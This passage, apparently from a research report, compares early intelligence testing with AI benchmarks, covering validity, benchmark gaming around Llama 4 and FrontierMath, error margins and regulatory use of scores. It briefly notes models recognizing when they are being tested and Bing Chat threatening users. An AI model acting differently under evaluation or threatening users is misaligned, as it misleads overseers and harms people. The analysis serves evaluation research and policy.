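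| METR's time horizon | Tracking progress across models | Forecasts and safety thresholds | A steady trend on software tasks | METR: not hours of independent work, and wide error bars | Earlier forecasts and calls to slow down |
| Indices of model ability | Mostly helping developers choose a model | Ranking countries and judging export controls | Direct comparisons of models, but none of the controls' effect | Artificial Analysis: a metric for developers | Ammunition for both sides on chip exports |
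| Benchmarks in the EU's AI Act | Comparing models in research | Helping to decide which models get extra duties | No catastrophes to check scores against | Eriksson and colleagues: not the main assurance of safety | No known designation on benchmark evidence so far |

In all nine cases, the evidence that the score suited the new decision was weak or missing when people began using it for that purpose. The same is true of many tests that later turned out well, so this similarity proves little. There are five other, more specific similarities to check.

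### Names, norms and caveats

All four historical tests were presented as measures of intelligence, although they consisted of tasks like repeating digits, tracing mazes and defining words. Some AI measures also have names broader than their tasks. Artificial Analysis calls its composite an Intelligence Index, and the AI Act would let an index of knowledge tests stand for "high impact capabilities". "Time horizon" is a milder case, because it suggests hours of independent work. SWE-bench and the medical exams have accurate names, and the broader conclusions came from OpenAI and Babylon.

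Researchers also exaggerate what tests measure. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving human tests to AI, found that the paper introducing the benchmark MMLU-Pro described three older benchmarks as measures of general intelligence. The people who built those three had made no such claim.

Norms that don't fit the test taker are easiest to see at Ellis Island and in the schools. The army had the same problem, since Terman's 62 "normal" adults were a poor standard for draftees. Duke Power mostly avoided it, because high-school graduates were at least a relevant comparison group for its workers. Among the AI cases, the medical exams show the problem most clearly, because examiners set the pass mark for people who had been through medical school. METR's horizons also depend on the comparison group, and would be much shorter if METR timed people who already knew the software. SWE-bench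 reports only the percentage of tasks solved and has no norm group.

AI models pose a further difficulty that Goddard didn't have. Validating a test usually takes results from many people, but *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), a study of tests for sexism, racism and morality, notes that it is unclear whether a model counts as an individual or a population. If a model counts as one person, it supplies a single data point, which can't show a correlation. Counting every conversation as a separate person gives plenty of points, but they may only show how the model reacts to different wording.

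Caveats got lost in most of the cases, sometimes because the testers themselves dropped them. Goddard took back most of his own, and Yerkes, who had warned against civilian use of the army tests, wrote the foreword to Brigham's book. The Duke Power case had no caveats to begin with. OpenAI kept its caveats about SWE-bench attached to the scores, and the AI Act includes caveats in the law itself. Even so, Branford and Kraft, who are critics of benchmarks, write that the Act requires the benchmarking of accuracy in high-risk systems, when it requires accuracy and only encourages benchmarks.

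Such losses happen easily in AI because, as *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) observes, researchers typically use benchmarks that someone else built. They can also happen within hours. ARC Prize, the foundation behind a benchmark of unfamiliar games called ARC-AGI-3, tested GPT-6 Astra in two ways. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the plain software that ARC Prize gives every model, and 99.9 percent with OpenAI's software, which preserves the model's reasoning between steps. Many reports compared the 99.9 percent with an older model's 7.8 percent, which came from the plain software, even though ARC Prize had published both of Astra's scores on launch day. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW had done the same. The improvement is still large when both models use the plain software, from 7.8 to 62.7 percent.

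### Explanations and the demand for numbers

The most damaging mistake in the historical cases was treating a ranking as an explanation, and it is the one the AI cases share least. Brigham attributed the army averages to race, and the white families' witnesses in Savannah attributed school scores to heredity. Goddard did this less than his reputation suggests, and Duke Power didn't do it at all. The only clear AI example is the ranking of countries, when people attribute the gap between American and Chinese models to export controls. METR avoided the mistake by looking for causes in Anthropic's internal data. In the coding, medical and legal cases, people disagree about what a model can do, and hardly anyone claims that its score explains why.

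Institutions wanted a number in all nine cases. Companies have another reason to want one, since Eriksson and colleagues describe ability benchmarks as part of corporate marketing, useful for attracting customers and investors. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* notes that chief executives now report to shareholders their models' scores on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions.

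But the Paris schools also wanted a number, and they had a good use for it. A more useful distinction is whether a different number would have changed the decision. In Savannah it would not have, and in Congress it probably would not have. In California's special classes it often would have, since many children scored above the cut-off when psychologists retested them. Better validation can help only in cases like California's, where the decision depends on the score.

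### Values in the design of a test

In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) compare IQ tests and machine learning benchmarks at the design stage. They treat intelligence as a "thick" concept, one people use to both describe and praise, like health or open-mindedness. Anyone who builds an intelligence test therefore has to decide which abilities deserve praise, and facts alone can't settle that. They argue that values enter through the choice of tasks, the standard of validity, and path dependence, which means that early choices make later alternatives harder to adopt.

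Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that psychologists do not avoid the problem of choosing tasks by defining intelligence statistically, as the general factor g. They note that g covers only the most general of the abilities psychologists study, and that researchers still worry that it changes with the set of tests. They also contrast the language benchmarks SuperGLUE and HELM. SuperGLUE averages eight tasks into one score for general language understanding, while HELM's designers list uses they consider socially important and admit that the list is incomplete.

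This part of the argument clearly applies to composite indices. Somebody decided that the Vals Index should follow the American economy and leave out manufacturing, and they could not have made that decision from data alone. It applies less to a single SWE-bench task. Choosing to test Python repairs reflects somebody's priorities, but whether a repair works is a matter of fact. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li accept this, and argue that values should guide the background choices and that only evidence should count after that.

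Of the three parallels, the argument about validity carries over best. It applies more widely because every test has to predict something, and people must choose what. The argument draws on what philosophers call inductive risk, the principle that people should demand more evidence when a mistake would do more harm. OpenAI and a hospital worry about opposite mistakes, so the same score can be good enough for one and not for the other.

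Path dependence in IQ testing only loosely resembles path dependence in AI benchmarking. A child with a low IQ score may get worse teaching and then do worse on the next test, which makes the first score look like a good prediction. A type of model that scores badly on benchmarks attracts less money, hardware and research, and so falls further behind. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li cite a finding that seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, involved matching sequences, which suits the transformer design behind today's language models. They say nobody knows whether other approaches would have done as well with the same investment.

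That may be right, but in the first case a child lost an education, while in the AI case any loss falls on society, which may have missed a better technology. Language models have also succeeded at tasks that were not on any leaderboard, such as solving a longstanding problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. This shows that their success is not just a product of the benchmarks, but it doesn't show that the alternatives would have failed.

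### Whom benchmark culture harms

Branford and Kraft look for the harm in AI research itself. They find in benchmarking four of the forms of oppression described by the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. Researchers work to raise scores on tests from which large companies profit most, and the people who write and label test questions often do so for low and unstable pay (exploitation). Small laboratories can't afford to compete, and work on less common languages gets little attention (marginalization). Users have to take scores on trust (powerlessness). The standards of a few Western institutions are treated as neutral (cultural imperialism). In an earlier study of 20 question-answering benchmarks, Kraft and two colleagues found that several had too many questions about men and Western places.

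Branford and Kraft don't think anyone intended this injustice. They call it avoidable because powerful companies could change the system and haven't.

Their case is strongest for the question writers and for people whose languages the popular benchmarks cover poorly. It is weaker for researchers whose work gets too little attention, and they concede that many readers would dispute the word "oppressive". Better validation also would not raise the question writers' pay.

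One objection is that public benchmarks can help outsiders. *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (2026) reports that benchmarks have lowered the barriers to entry in its field, the atom-by-atom modeling of materials and molecules. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* grants that benchmarks favor big laboratories but considers their contribution to progress undeniable. A small group can prove on a public test that its method is good, instead of having to rely on its reputation. Branford and Kraft could reply that newcomers still compete on terms that others set. Which effect is larger probably depends on how much it costs to compete, and evidence from one scientific field can't settle the question for the largest language models.

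### Llama 4, FrontierMath and power over the test

AI companies have done things close to paying for the test, seeing the questions in advance, and taking it 27 times and submitting the best result, none of which an immigrant at Ellis Island could do.

Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants there before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025. Even if all the variants had been equally good, one would have scored highest by luck.

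The size of this effect is in dispute. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, from the company that runs the site, puts it at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and rejects a simulated gain of more than 100 points because its size depends on an assumption about how much scores vary. Arena scores work like chess ratings:

share of votes won = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−lead ÷ 400))

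A lead of 11 points means winning 51.6 percent of the votes, and a lead of 100 means 64 percent. LMArena adds that new votes after release soon remove the effect of luck, and that a benchmark is meant to help developers find their best model. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since several of Singh's co-authors work for Cohere, which competes on LMArena's leaderboard.

LMArena's defense works only if the company releases the model it tested. Meta's high-scoring entry was an experimental version that differed from the model people could download. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made clear that it had customized the model to please voters. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, which showed long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. In Meta's favor, heise online's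 *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customized versions and that Meta had labelled the entry experimental.

Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the results were "fudged a little bit" (The Decoder, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*). He had also said he had almost nothing to do with the project after the first Llama, so the published comparisons are better evidence than his remark.

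Ownership of the test became an issue with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems, owns them, and can see the solutions to all but a holdout set of 50. Many of the mathematicians who wrote them did not know this. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. OpenAI then announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25 percent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reports that Epoch AI later measured about 10 percent, though the model and the problem set may both have changed in between.

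This was a bad arrangement, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI cheated. Access to the solutions also can't explain most of the later progress. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to give the problems to other companies, yet Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 13 points on the hardest tier, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

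Ordinary mistakes may have distorted the scores more. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. Scores rose but the order of the models stayed broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch AI's announcements. The errors would therefore have mattered little to anyone using the benchmark to rank models, but a cut-off based on the old scores would have been in the wrong place.

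Tuning is a larger problem for AI than it was for Binet, who worried only about parents coaching a child. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats a benchmark as an election in which the datasets are voters and training on them is manipulation. It calculates how many datasets a developer would have to train on to rank first. The history of intelligence testing offers little guidance on tuning, which makes models look more able, because the worst errors in that history made people look less able than they were.

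Models also change much faster than people. On FrontierMath's hardest tier, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10 percent in early 2026. Fable 5 reached about 88 percent within months, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* then reported 98 percent. Evidence about how a model's scores relate to its work may be out of date before it is published. This speed also makes a wrong low score less serious for a model than for a child, who could spend years in the wrong class.

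### Who pays for a mistake

A diagnosis of feeblemindedness wronged the immigrant who was tested, whereas an AI benchmark score puts the people who rely on it at risk, rather than the model. A patient with severe asthma may wait too long for treatment because a chatbot with good exam results recommended an appointment instead of emergency care, and a worker may lose a job to software that does the work badly. Most of these harms come from scores that are too high, but scores that are too low can also do harm, for instance by keeping a useful tool out of a clinic.

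Claims about heredity have no exact counterpart in AI. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li acknowledge that researchers of human intelligence study hereditary and environmental causes in a way that benchmark researchers do not. The ranking of countries comes closest, but Kimi K3's poor results at hacking are not evidence of Chinese people's abilities, and Moonshot can train a better model.

The costs of the two possible errors also differ. When a test gives a warning that has probability p of being true, acting on it makes sense if:

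p × cost of ignoring a true warning > (1 − p) × cost of heeding a false one

If ignoring a true alarm would do 19 times as much harm as acting on a false one, acting is justified at any probability above 5 percent. For AI developers, ignoring a true alarm is usually the more harmful mistake. At Ellis Island, a false alarm could keep someone from settling in America, while a missed case did the country rather little harm.

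Supporters of immigration restriction would not have accepted that last estimate. They believed that admitting the wrong people would damage the nation for generations, and applying the same formula to that belief leads to exclusion. They were wrong about the danger, and they gave almost no weight to the people they shut out. So the formula still requires evidence about the size of the threat, and it matters a good deal whether the people who call for a precaution are also the ones it would harm.

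### How far the analogy goes

Intelligence tests were useful for some decisions in the historical cases. The army tests were of some use for sorting recruits, and in Florida a screening test found able children whom teachers had missed. A test that fails at one decision may still be the best available guide to another, so these cases don't show that intelligence tests are worthless, let alone that benchmarks are.

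The analogy can't show that benchmarks are racist. The racism in the historical cases lay mostly in the conclusions that Brigham, Terman and the Savannah witnesses drew from group averages, and in how officials used those conclusions. A benchmark made up mainly of Western questions may well hide a model's failures with other users. To find out, researchers have to count the questions, as Kraft and her colleagues did, and then test the model with those users.

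The analogy supports demanding evidence about a test's new use from whoever proposes it. Goddard had a carefully marked test, trained staff and a plausible theory, but he still needed to know how the immigrants managed once they had settled. Similarly, a company whose model has an excellent benchmark score still needs to check how the model does at the job.

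## What would justify using a research benchmark for a decision

Testing a model on the job itself is slow and expensive, so people would like to use a benchmark instead. That works only if the benchmark measures something the job requires, and most people who use a score know little about the benchmark except its name. Two large studies examined how well benchmarks measure what their names suggest.

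### Do benchmarks measure what they name?

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the review of 445 language-model benchmarks that Branford and Kraft cite. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers from leading conferences to 2,189, and a small OpenAI model narrowed those to 522. Then 29 experts kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and they answered a fixed list of questions about each.

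About 37 percent of the papers gave a contested definition of what they set out to measure, and 22 percent gave none. The reviewers counted 53 percent as offering evidence of construct validity, but that count was generous because it accepted authors' suggestions that their own design better captured what users wanted. Only 31 percent compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, the comparison a decision-maker most needs. Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks, and only 16 percent used margins of error or statistical tests to compare results.

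Many benchmark makers also used whatever questions were easy to get. Bean and colleagues cite AIME, an American mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its writers choose numbers easy to work with on paper, so a model's score is poor evidence of how well it handles harder ones.

Two reviewers read each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the review's percentages are rough. The review also describes only what authors wrote about their benchmarks, and a benchmark may work well even if its authors never checked.

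In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 56 benchmarks, 17 of ability and 39 of safety, by running 53 models on them. They grouped the benchmarks by the quality each was supposed to measure. They dropped four because the models' scores were too close together and four because the scores depended on how models formatted their answers. For every pair of the remaining 48, they calculated how closely the model rankings agreed. Benchmarks of the same quality should rank the models similarly, and agree more than benchmarks of different qualities do, much as Cronbach and Meehl expected of tests for people.

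The safety benchmarks often failed the first check. Correlations among tests of refusal (whether a model declines harmful requests), bias, and the ability to recognize unsafe content were frequently close to zero or negative. A company whose model did well on one refusal test and badly on another could truthfully report only the good result.

The ability benchmarks failed the second check. Their scores agreed well with one another, but scores on reasoning tests agreed with scores on knowledge tests about as closely as with scores on other reasoning tests. Desai and colleagues did not adjust for the general factor in models' scores, so a distinct reasoning ability might still appear if they did. Without that adjustment, a high "reasoning" score is mainly evidence that a model is good overall.

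How a benchmark is scored sometimes mattered more than the concept it tests. In a statistical model that included both, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When Desai and colleagues grouped the formats into just two categories, graded by another AI model or not, a shared concept no longer predicted agreement.

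BBQ is a benchmark of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that picks John may be biased or may just reason badly. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with their rankings on reasoning tests than with their rankings on other bias tests; the average correlation was 0.15 higher. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result, so readers may mistake better reasoning for greater fairness.

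Weak agreement doesn't prove that the safety tests are bad. Desai and colleagues compare them with the Apgar score, which is the sum of doctors' ratings of five signs in a newborn that need not go together. A model might likewise refuse to help with weapons but agree to write insults. Tests of each could then both be sound, but a rule requiring a good score on "a refusal benchmark" would be too vague to enforce. Scores on some safety tests were related as they should be. Models that scored high on refusal tended to score low on tests of over-refusal, which check whether a model turns down harmless requests.

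### When a ranking is enough

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt thinks benchmarks are broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he accepts most of the criticisms but argues that benchmarks can rank models correctly even when their scores mean little on their own.

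Hardt's evidence comes mostly from image recognition. In the 2010s researchers competed on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and models that did better there usually did better on other sets of images too. Hardt and Olawale Salaudeen later built ImageNot from messy web data, keeping it similar to ImageNet in size but otherwise as different as they could. They trained the main models of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, and the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy percentages, however, differed even between similar datasets.

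This supports using a benchmark to choose between models but not to set a cut-off. Suppose two models score 90 and 80 percent on one dataset and 60 and 50 percent on another. The order is the same, but a cut-off of 75 percent would pass both models on the first dataset and neither on the second.

Hardt doubts that rankings of language models are as stable. Nobody outside a company knows what its model was trained on, so a weaker model may win because its training included more material like the test. He suggests training every model on the same practice material before testing it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) supports him. It found that model rankings on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA, differed noticeably when the models were tested directly but agreed much better after each model had adapted to the task.

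Whether to use the ranking before or after practice depends on the decision. A hospital that will use a model as sold should use the ranking before practice. Someone worried about what criminals could do with a downloadable model should care more about the ranking after practice, because criminals can train the model further.

Rankings that combine many tasks have a further problem, which Hardt takes from voting theory. Adding weak models to the list can change the order at the top. Suppose an index ranks models by their average place on three tasks. Model A beats Model B on the first two and loses on the third, so A leads. Then two weaker models join. They come third and fourth on the first two tasks, but on the third they both finish between B and A. A's places are now 1, 1 and 4, an average of 2, while B's are still 2, 2 and 1, an average of about 1.7, so B leads even though neither model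 has changed.

### How much evidence to demand

Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, are among those most doubtful about basing oversight on scores. They start from Goodhart's law, which holds that people who know how they will be assessed start working toward the measure instead of the goal behind it. Volkswagen, for example, installed software in its diesel cars that recognized an emissions test and changed how the car ran during the test. Gasser and colleagues expect every AI metric to decay in a similar way, and think that replacing it with a better one only delays the problem.

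Gasser and colleagues prefer to govern by inquiry. On a social platform, for example, engineers, independent researchers and affected users would meet regularly to ask who is being harmed and what would count as evidence of failure. Regulators would still measure, but they would use several measures without merging them into one score, and keep checking whether each still tracks what it should.

They overstate how quickly a metric decays when they write that models adapt during testing. An ordinary benchmark run doesn't change a model's weights, so a test the developer has never seen can still be informative the first time it is used. Their proposal must also eventually lead to a decision. Binet and Simon built their scale because experts without a common standard kept reaching different conclusions about the same child, and a panel judging an AI model could have the same trouble.

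Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, would let people reuse a test once they had shown that it was valid enough for the new purpose. They separate the broad idea being measured, an explicit definition of it, the instrument, and the resulting measurements. To measure how often a chatbot demeans social groups, evaluators first decide which groups to include and what counts as demeaning, such as comparing people to animals or to a disease. They then choose who will label the chatbot's answers and write instructions for the labelers. Separating the definition from the instrument lets people who know nothing about machine learning dispute the definition, which may affect them more than the scoring method does.

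*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) starts from the claim that somebody wants to make. Solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad is decent evidence that a model can answer textbook questions on linear algebra, but much weaker evidence that it reasons as well as a human expert, which also takes common sense and adaptability. The further a claim goes beyond what the test measured, the more evidence it needs. A test that fails to measure reasoning can still support a narrower claim, and Salaudeen and colleagues point out that nobody could build a new test for every claim. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* presents this approach to policymakers.

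Officials will probably find Salaudeen's approach easier, since they usually have to work with existing benchmarks. But if they skip the definitions that Wallach and colleagues ask for, they may end up regulating whatever the available test measures. The disagreement among refusal tests shows how much results can depend on the definition of a word that everyone thinks they understand.

All this takes time, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that demanding too much evidence can delay action until it is too late. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies spent years calling for more research to put off regulation. AI companies also control much of the evidence about their products. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023.

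Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do with their systems from rules about how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is the first kind and a requirement for nutrition labels is the second. They argue that limited evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but that it is a reason to adopt evidence-producing rules sooner. They list 15 goals for such rules, including registering models, publishing risk assessments, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

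This removes most of the conflict with people who want validation first, because a reporting duty needs much less justification than a ban. Casper and colleagues call the harm from wrongly making a company register a model practically negligible, which seems fair. They are less convincing about the burden of their other measures. An independent risk assessment costs more than filling in a form, and a small developer might struggle to find an assessor.

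### From a score to a decision

Take an invented case. A regulator has a benchmark of 500 hacking tasks, and a new model solves 400 of them, or 80 percent. The regulator must decide whether to hold up the model's release, because criminals might use it to break into the networks of small businesses. An argument for doing so needs five claims:

| Step | Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The model can solve about 80 percent of tasks like these | Correct marking, a margin of error, and a check for leaked answers |
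| Ability | It is good at hacking in general | Similar results on new tasks and in other formats, beyond what its general ability predicts |
| Behavior in use | Criminals could get the released model to attack real networks | Attempts to defeat its safeguards, and trials of people attacking test networks with and without it |
| Consequence | More small businesses would suffer break-ins | Tests against defended networks, incident reports, and a comparison with models that criminals already have |
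| Action | Holding up the release would prevent more harm than it causes | Estimates of what a delay would cost and what milder measures would achieve |

Statistics can help most with the first claim. If the 500 tasks are a random sample from a much larger set, the 95 percent margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.035

So the model would probably solve between 76.5 and 83.5 percent of the larger set. If the regulator's cut-off is 78 percent, the score doesn't show whether the model is above or below it. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many tasks, or 2,000.

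Real benchmarks are seldom random samples. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 17 percent used random sampling even for some of their questions. Tasks also tend to come in batches. Suppose that the 500 tasks cover 50 programs, with ten tasks each, and that a model's results on tasks from the same program correlate at 0.2. Each task then adds less new information, and the 500 are worth only about as much as:

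500 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 179 independent tasks

The margin grows from 3.5 points to 5.9. Neither figure includes error from wrong answer keys or leaked answers, which would distort the score no matter how many tasks there were.

More tasks of the same kind would not support the later claims either. To show a general ability, the regulator should include tests in a different format, because format alone had a large effect on the rankings in Desai's study. Behavior in use is harder to establish because models can recognize tests. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for dangerous behavior, also warns of this. The consequence of the decision depends largely on what else is available. If criminals can already download a model that hacks equally well, holding up this one would prevent little harm and would deprive the businesses of a tool for finding their own weaknesses.

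Even good evidence for every claim can leave a lot of doubt. Suppose the score is exactly right and each of the four later claims is 90 percent likely if the ones before it are true. The probability that all four are true is then 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. A regulator might reasonably act on that, but not with the 95 percent confidence that came with the score.

### A hundred models

A second invented example shows what happens when the regulator applies the test to many models. Of 100 models, 5 are dangerous. The test flags 90 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 20 percent of the rest. On average, the results are:

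| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Not dangerous | 19 | 76 | 95 |
| Total | 23.5 | 76.5 | 100 |

The test flags about 24 models, of which fewer than 5 are dangerous. Although the test catches nine out of ten dangerous models, a flagged model has a 19 percent chance of being dangerous (4.5 ÷ 23.5). Safe models are so much more common than dangerous ones that even a modest error rate among them produces most of the flags.

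A regulator who banned every flagged model would ban about four harmless ones for each dangerous one. If the only alternative were to release them all, the ban might still be worthwhile, provided that releasing a dangerous model does more than about four times as much harm as banning a safe one. But the regulator could also hold back the 24 flagged models briefly and examine them more closely. They make up a quarter of all the models and include nearly all of the dangerous ones.

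Suppose the closer examination also catches 90 percent of the dangerous models but wrongly flags only 5 percent of the safe ones. About 4 dangerous models and 1 safe one would remain, and the case for banning those 5 would be much stronger. This assumes the two tests' errors are unrelated. If the same harmless behavior triggers both tests, the second would repeat the first one's errors.

Whether a regulator can clear the models that the test doesn't flag depends on how many dangerous ones it misses. If the test catches 90 percent of dangerous models, an unflagged model has about a 1 in 150 chance of being dangerous. If it catches only half, it misses 2.5 dangerous models on average, and the chance rises to about 1 in 31 (2.5 ÷ 78.5). The chance before the test was 1 in 20, so passing lowers it only somewhat. A regulator could still use this test to decide which models to examine first, but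 not to declare a model safe.

In practice nobody knows the catch rate. A test that catches only half of dangerous models would still look excellent in one of every 32 five-model trials, on average, by catching all five (0.5⁵ = 1/32). Evaluators could get a better estimate by training many models to have a known dangerous ability and counting how many the test catches. They would need to repeat this because the rate may fall once developers learn what the test contains.

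### What would help

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish every question, with each model's response and mark, along with the overall score. The same researchers have built an archive, OpenEval, with more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions. Such data can reveal questions that strong models fail and weak ones pass, which often means that the answer key is wrong. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours of computing on advanced chips to collect comparable data for their study, and have released the data for others to reuse.

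One objection to publishing test questions is that they end up in training data. OpenEval considers this manageable and asks for release only where it is legal and ethical. For tests of hacking or weapons skills, publication could also help attackers, so evaluators should probably share the questions with vetted researchers and, once they retire the test, publish only what is safe. Even full publication would mainly help to check the score and the ability behind it, and can't show what happens when people use the model.

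A statement of intended use takes much less work. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which reviews 52 studies of how to evaluate AI, found agreement that reporting is a weak point. Bean and colleagues ask benchmark makers to define what they measure and list what they leave out. This would help careful readers, but a warning from the test's maker isn't enough, since Goddard and Yerkes both published warnings and then undermined them. Whoever proposes a new use should also have to write down the decision, the cut-off, and the evidence for each step between them.

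Gasser and colleagues want a benchmark to expire unless somebody shows that it still works. This would stop people from relying on a test just because it is familiar. OpenEval reports that by 2023 RealToxicityPrompts, a popular benchmark of offensive text, could no longer distinguish between several versions of GPT. Researchers still used it widely after 2024. Signs of trouble include a sudden jump to near-perfect scores, leaked questions, and scores that rise while real-world results don't.

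An expiry date could backfire if the safeguards lapsed with the test, because a company would then gain from delaying the replacement. The safeguards should stay in force until the new test is ready. Regulators should also run the old and new tests on the same models for a while, so they can tell a change in the models from a change in the test.

Field trials provide the evidence about use and consequences that benchmarks lack. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that American law on performance measurement and government purchasing already allows agencies to require continued evaluation after a system is in use. An agency buying a chatbot for benefit claims, for example, could introduce it at a few offices first and compare their errors with those at other offices. A trial like this would have caught the problem in the Oxford study, where users did not get all the information the chatbots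 could provide.

Trials can't cover every harm. Detecting rare harms takes many participants, and nobody should run a trial to find out whether a model will help with a chemical attack. Knowledge at Wharton's *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* (2026) proposes a standardized, independently verified system for tracking harms that trials miss. The system's records could eventually show which benchmark scores correlate with real incidents, but only after people have been hurt. Little of this monitoring exists yet. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 NIST report that found monitoring after release was much less developed than testing before it.

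Outside evaluators could check a company's claims, but *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that these evaluators often get limited access, little information and not much time. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. The access evaluators get should depend on the claim they are checking. They need a version without safeguards to judge whether a model can hack, and the version the public will get to judge whether criminals could use it. Apollo Research also wants evaluators to be able to inspect a model's internal workings, because the model's answers may not reveal that it has recognized a test. Apollo does this work and would benefit from such a rule, but its reasoning is sound.

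Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the problem that access alone doesn't guarantee useful results. METR saw Anthropic's internal data, but readers could not see most of what METR found most informative. One rule that Casper and colleagues propose would help by requiring independent assessors to report their access and methods along with their findings. If an evaluator found nothing dangerous after only two days with a model, a regulator would need to know how short the evaluation was, because that result gives little reason to clear the model.
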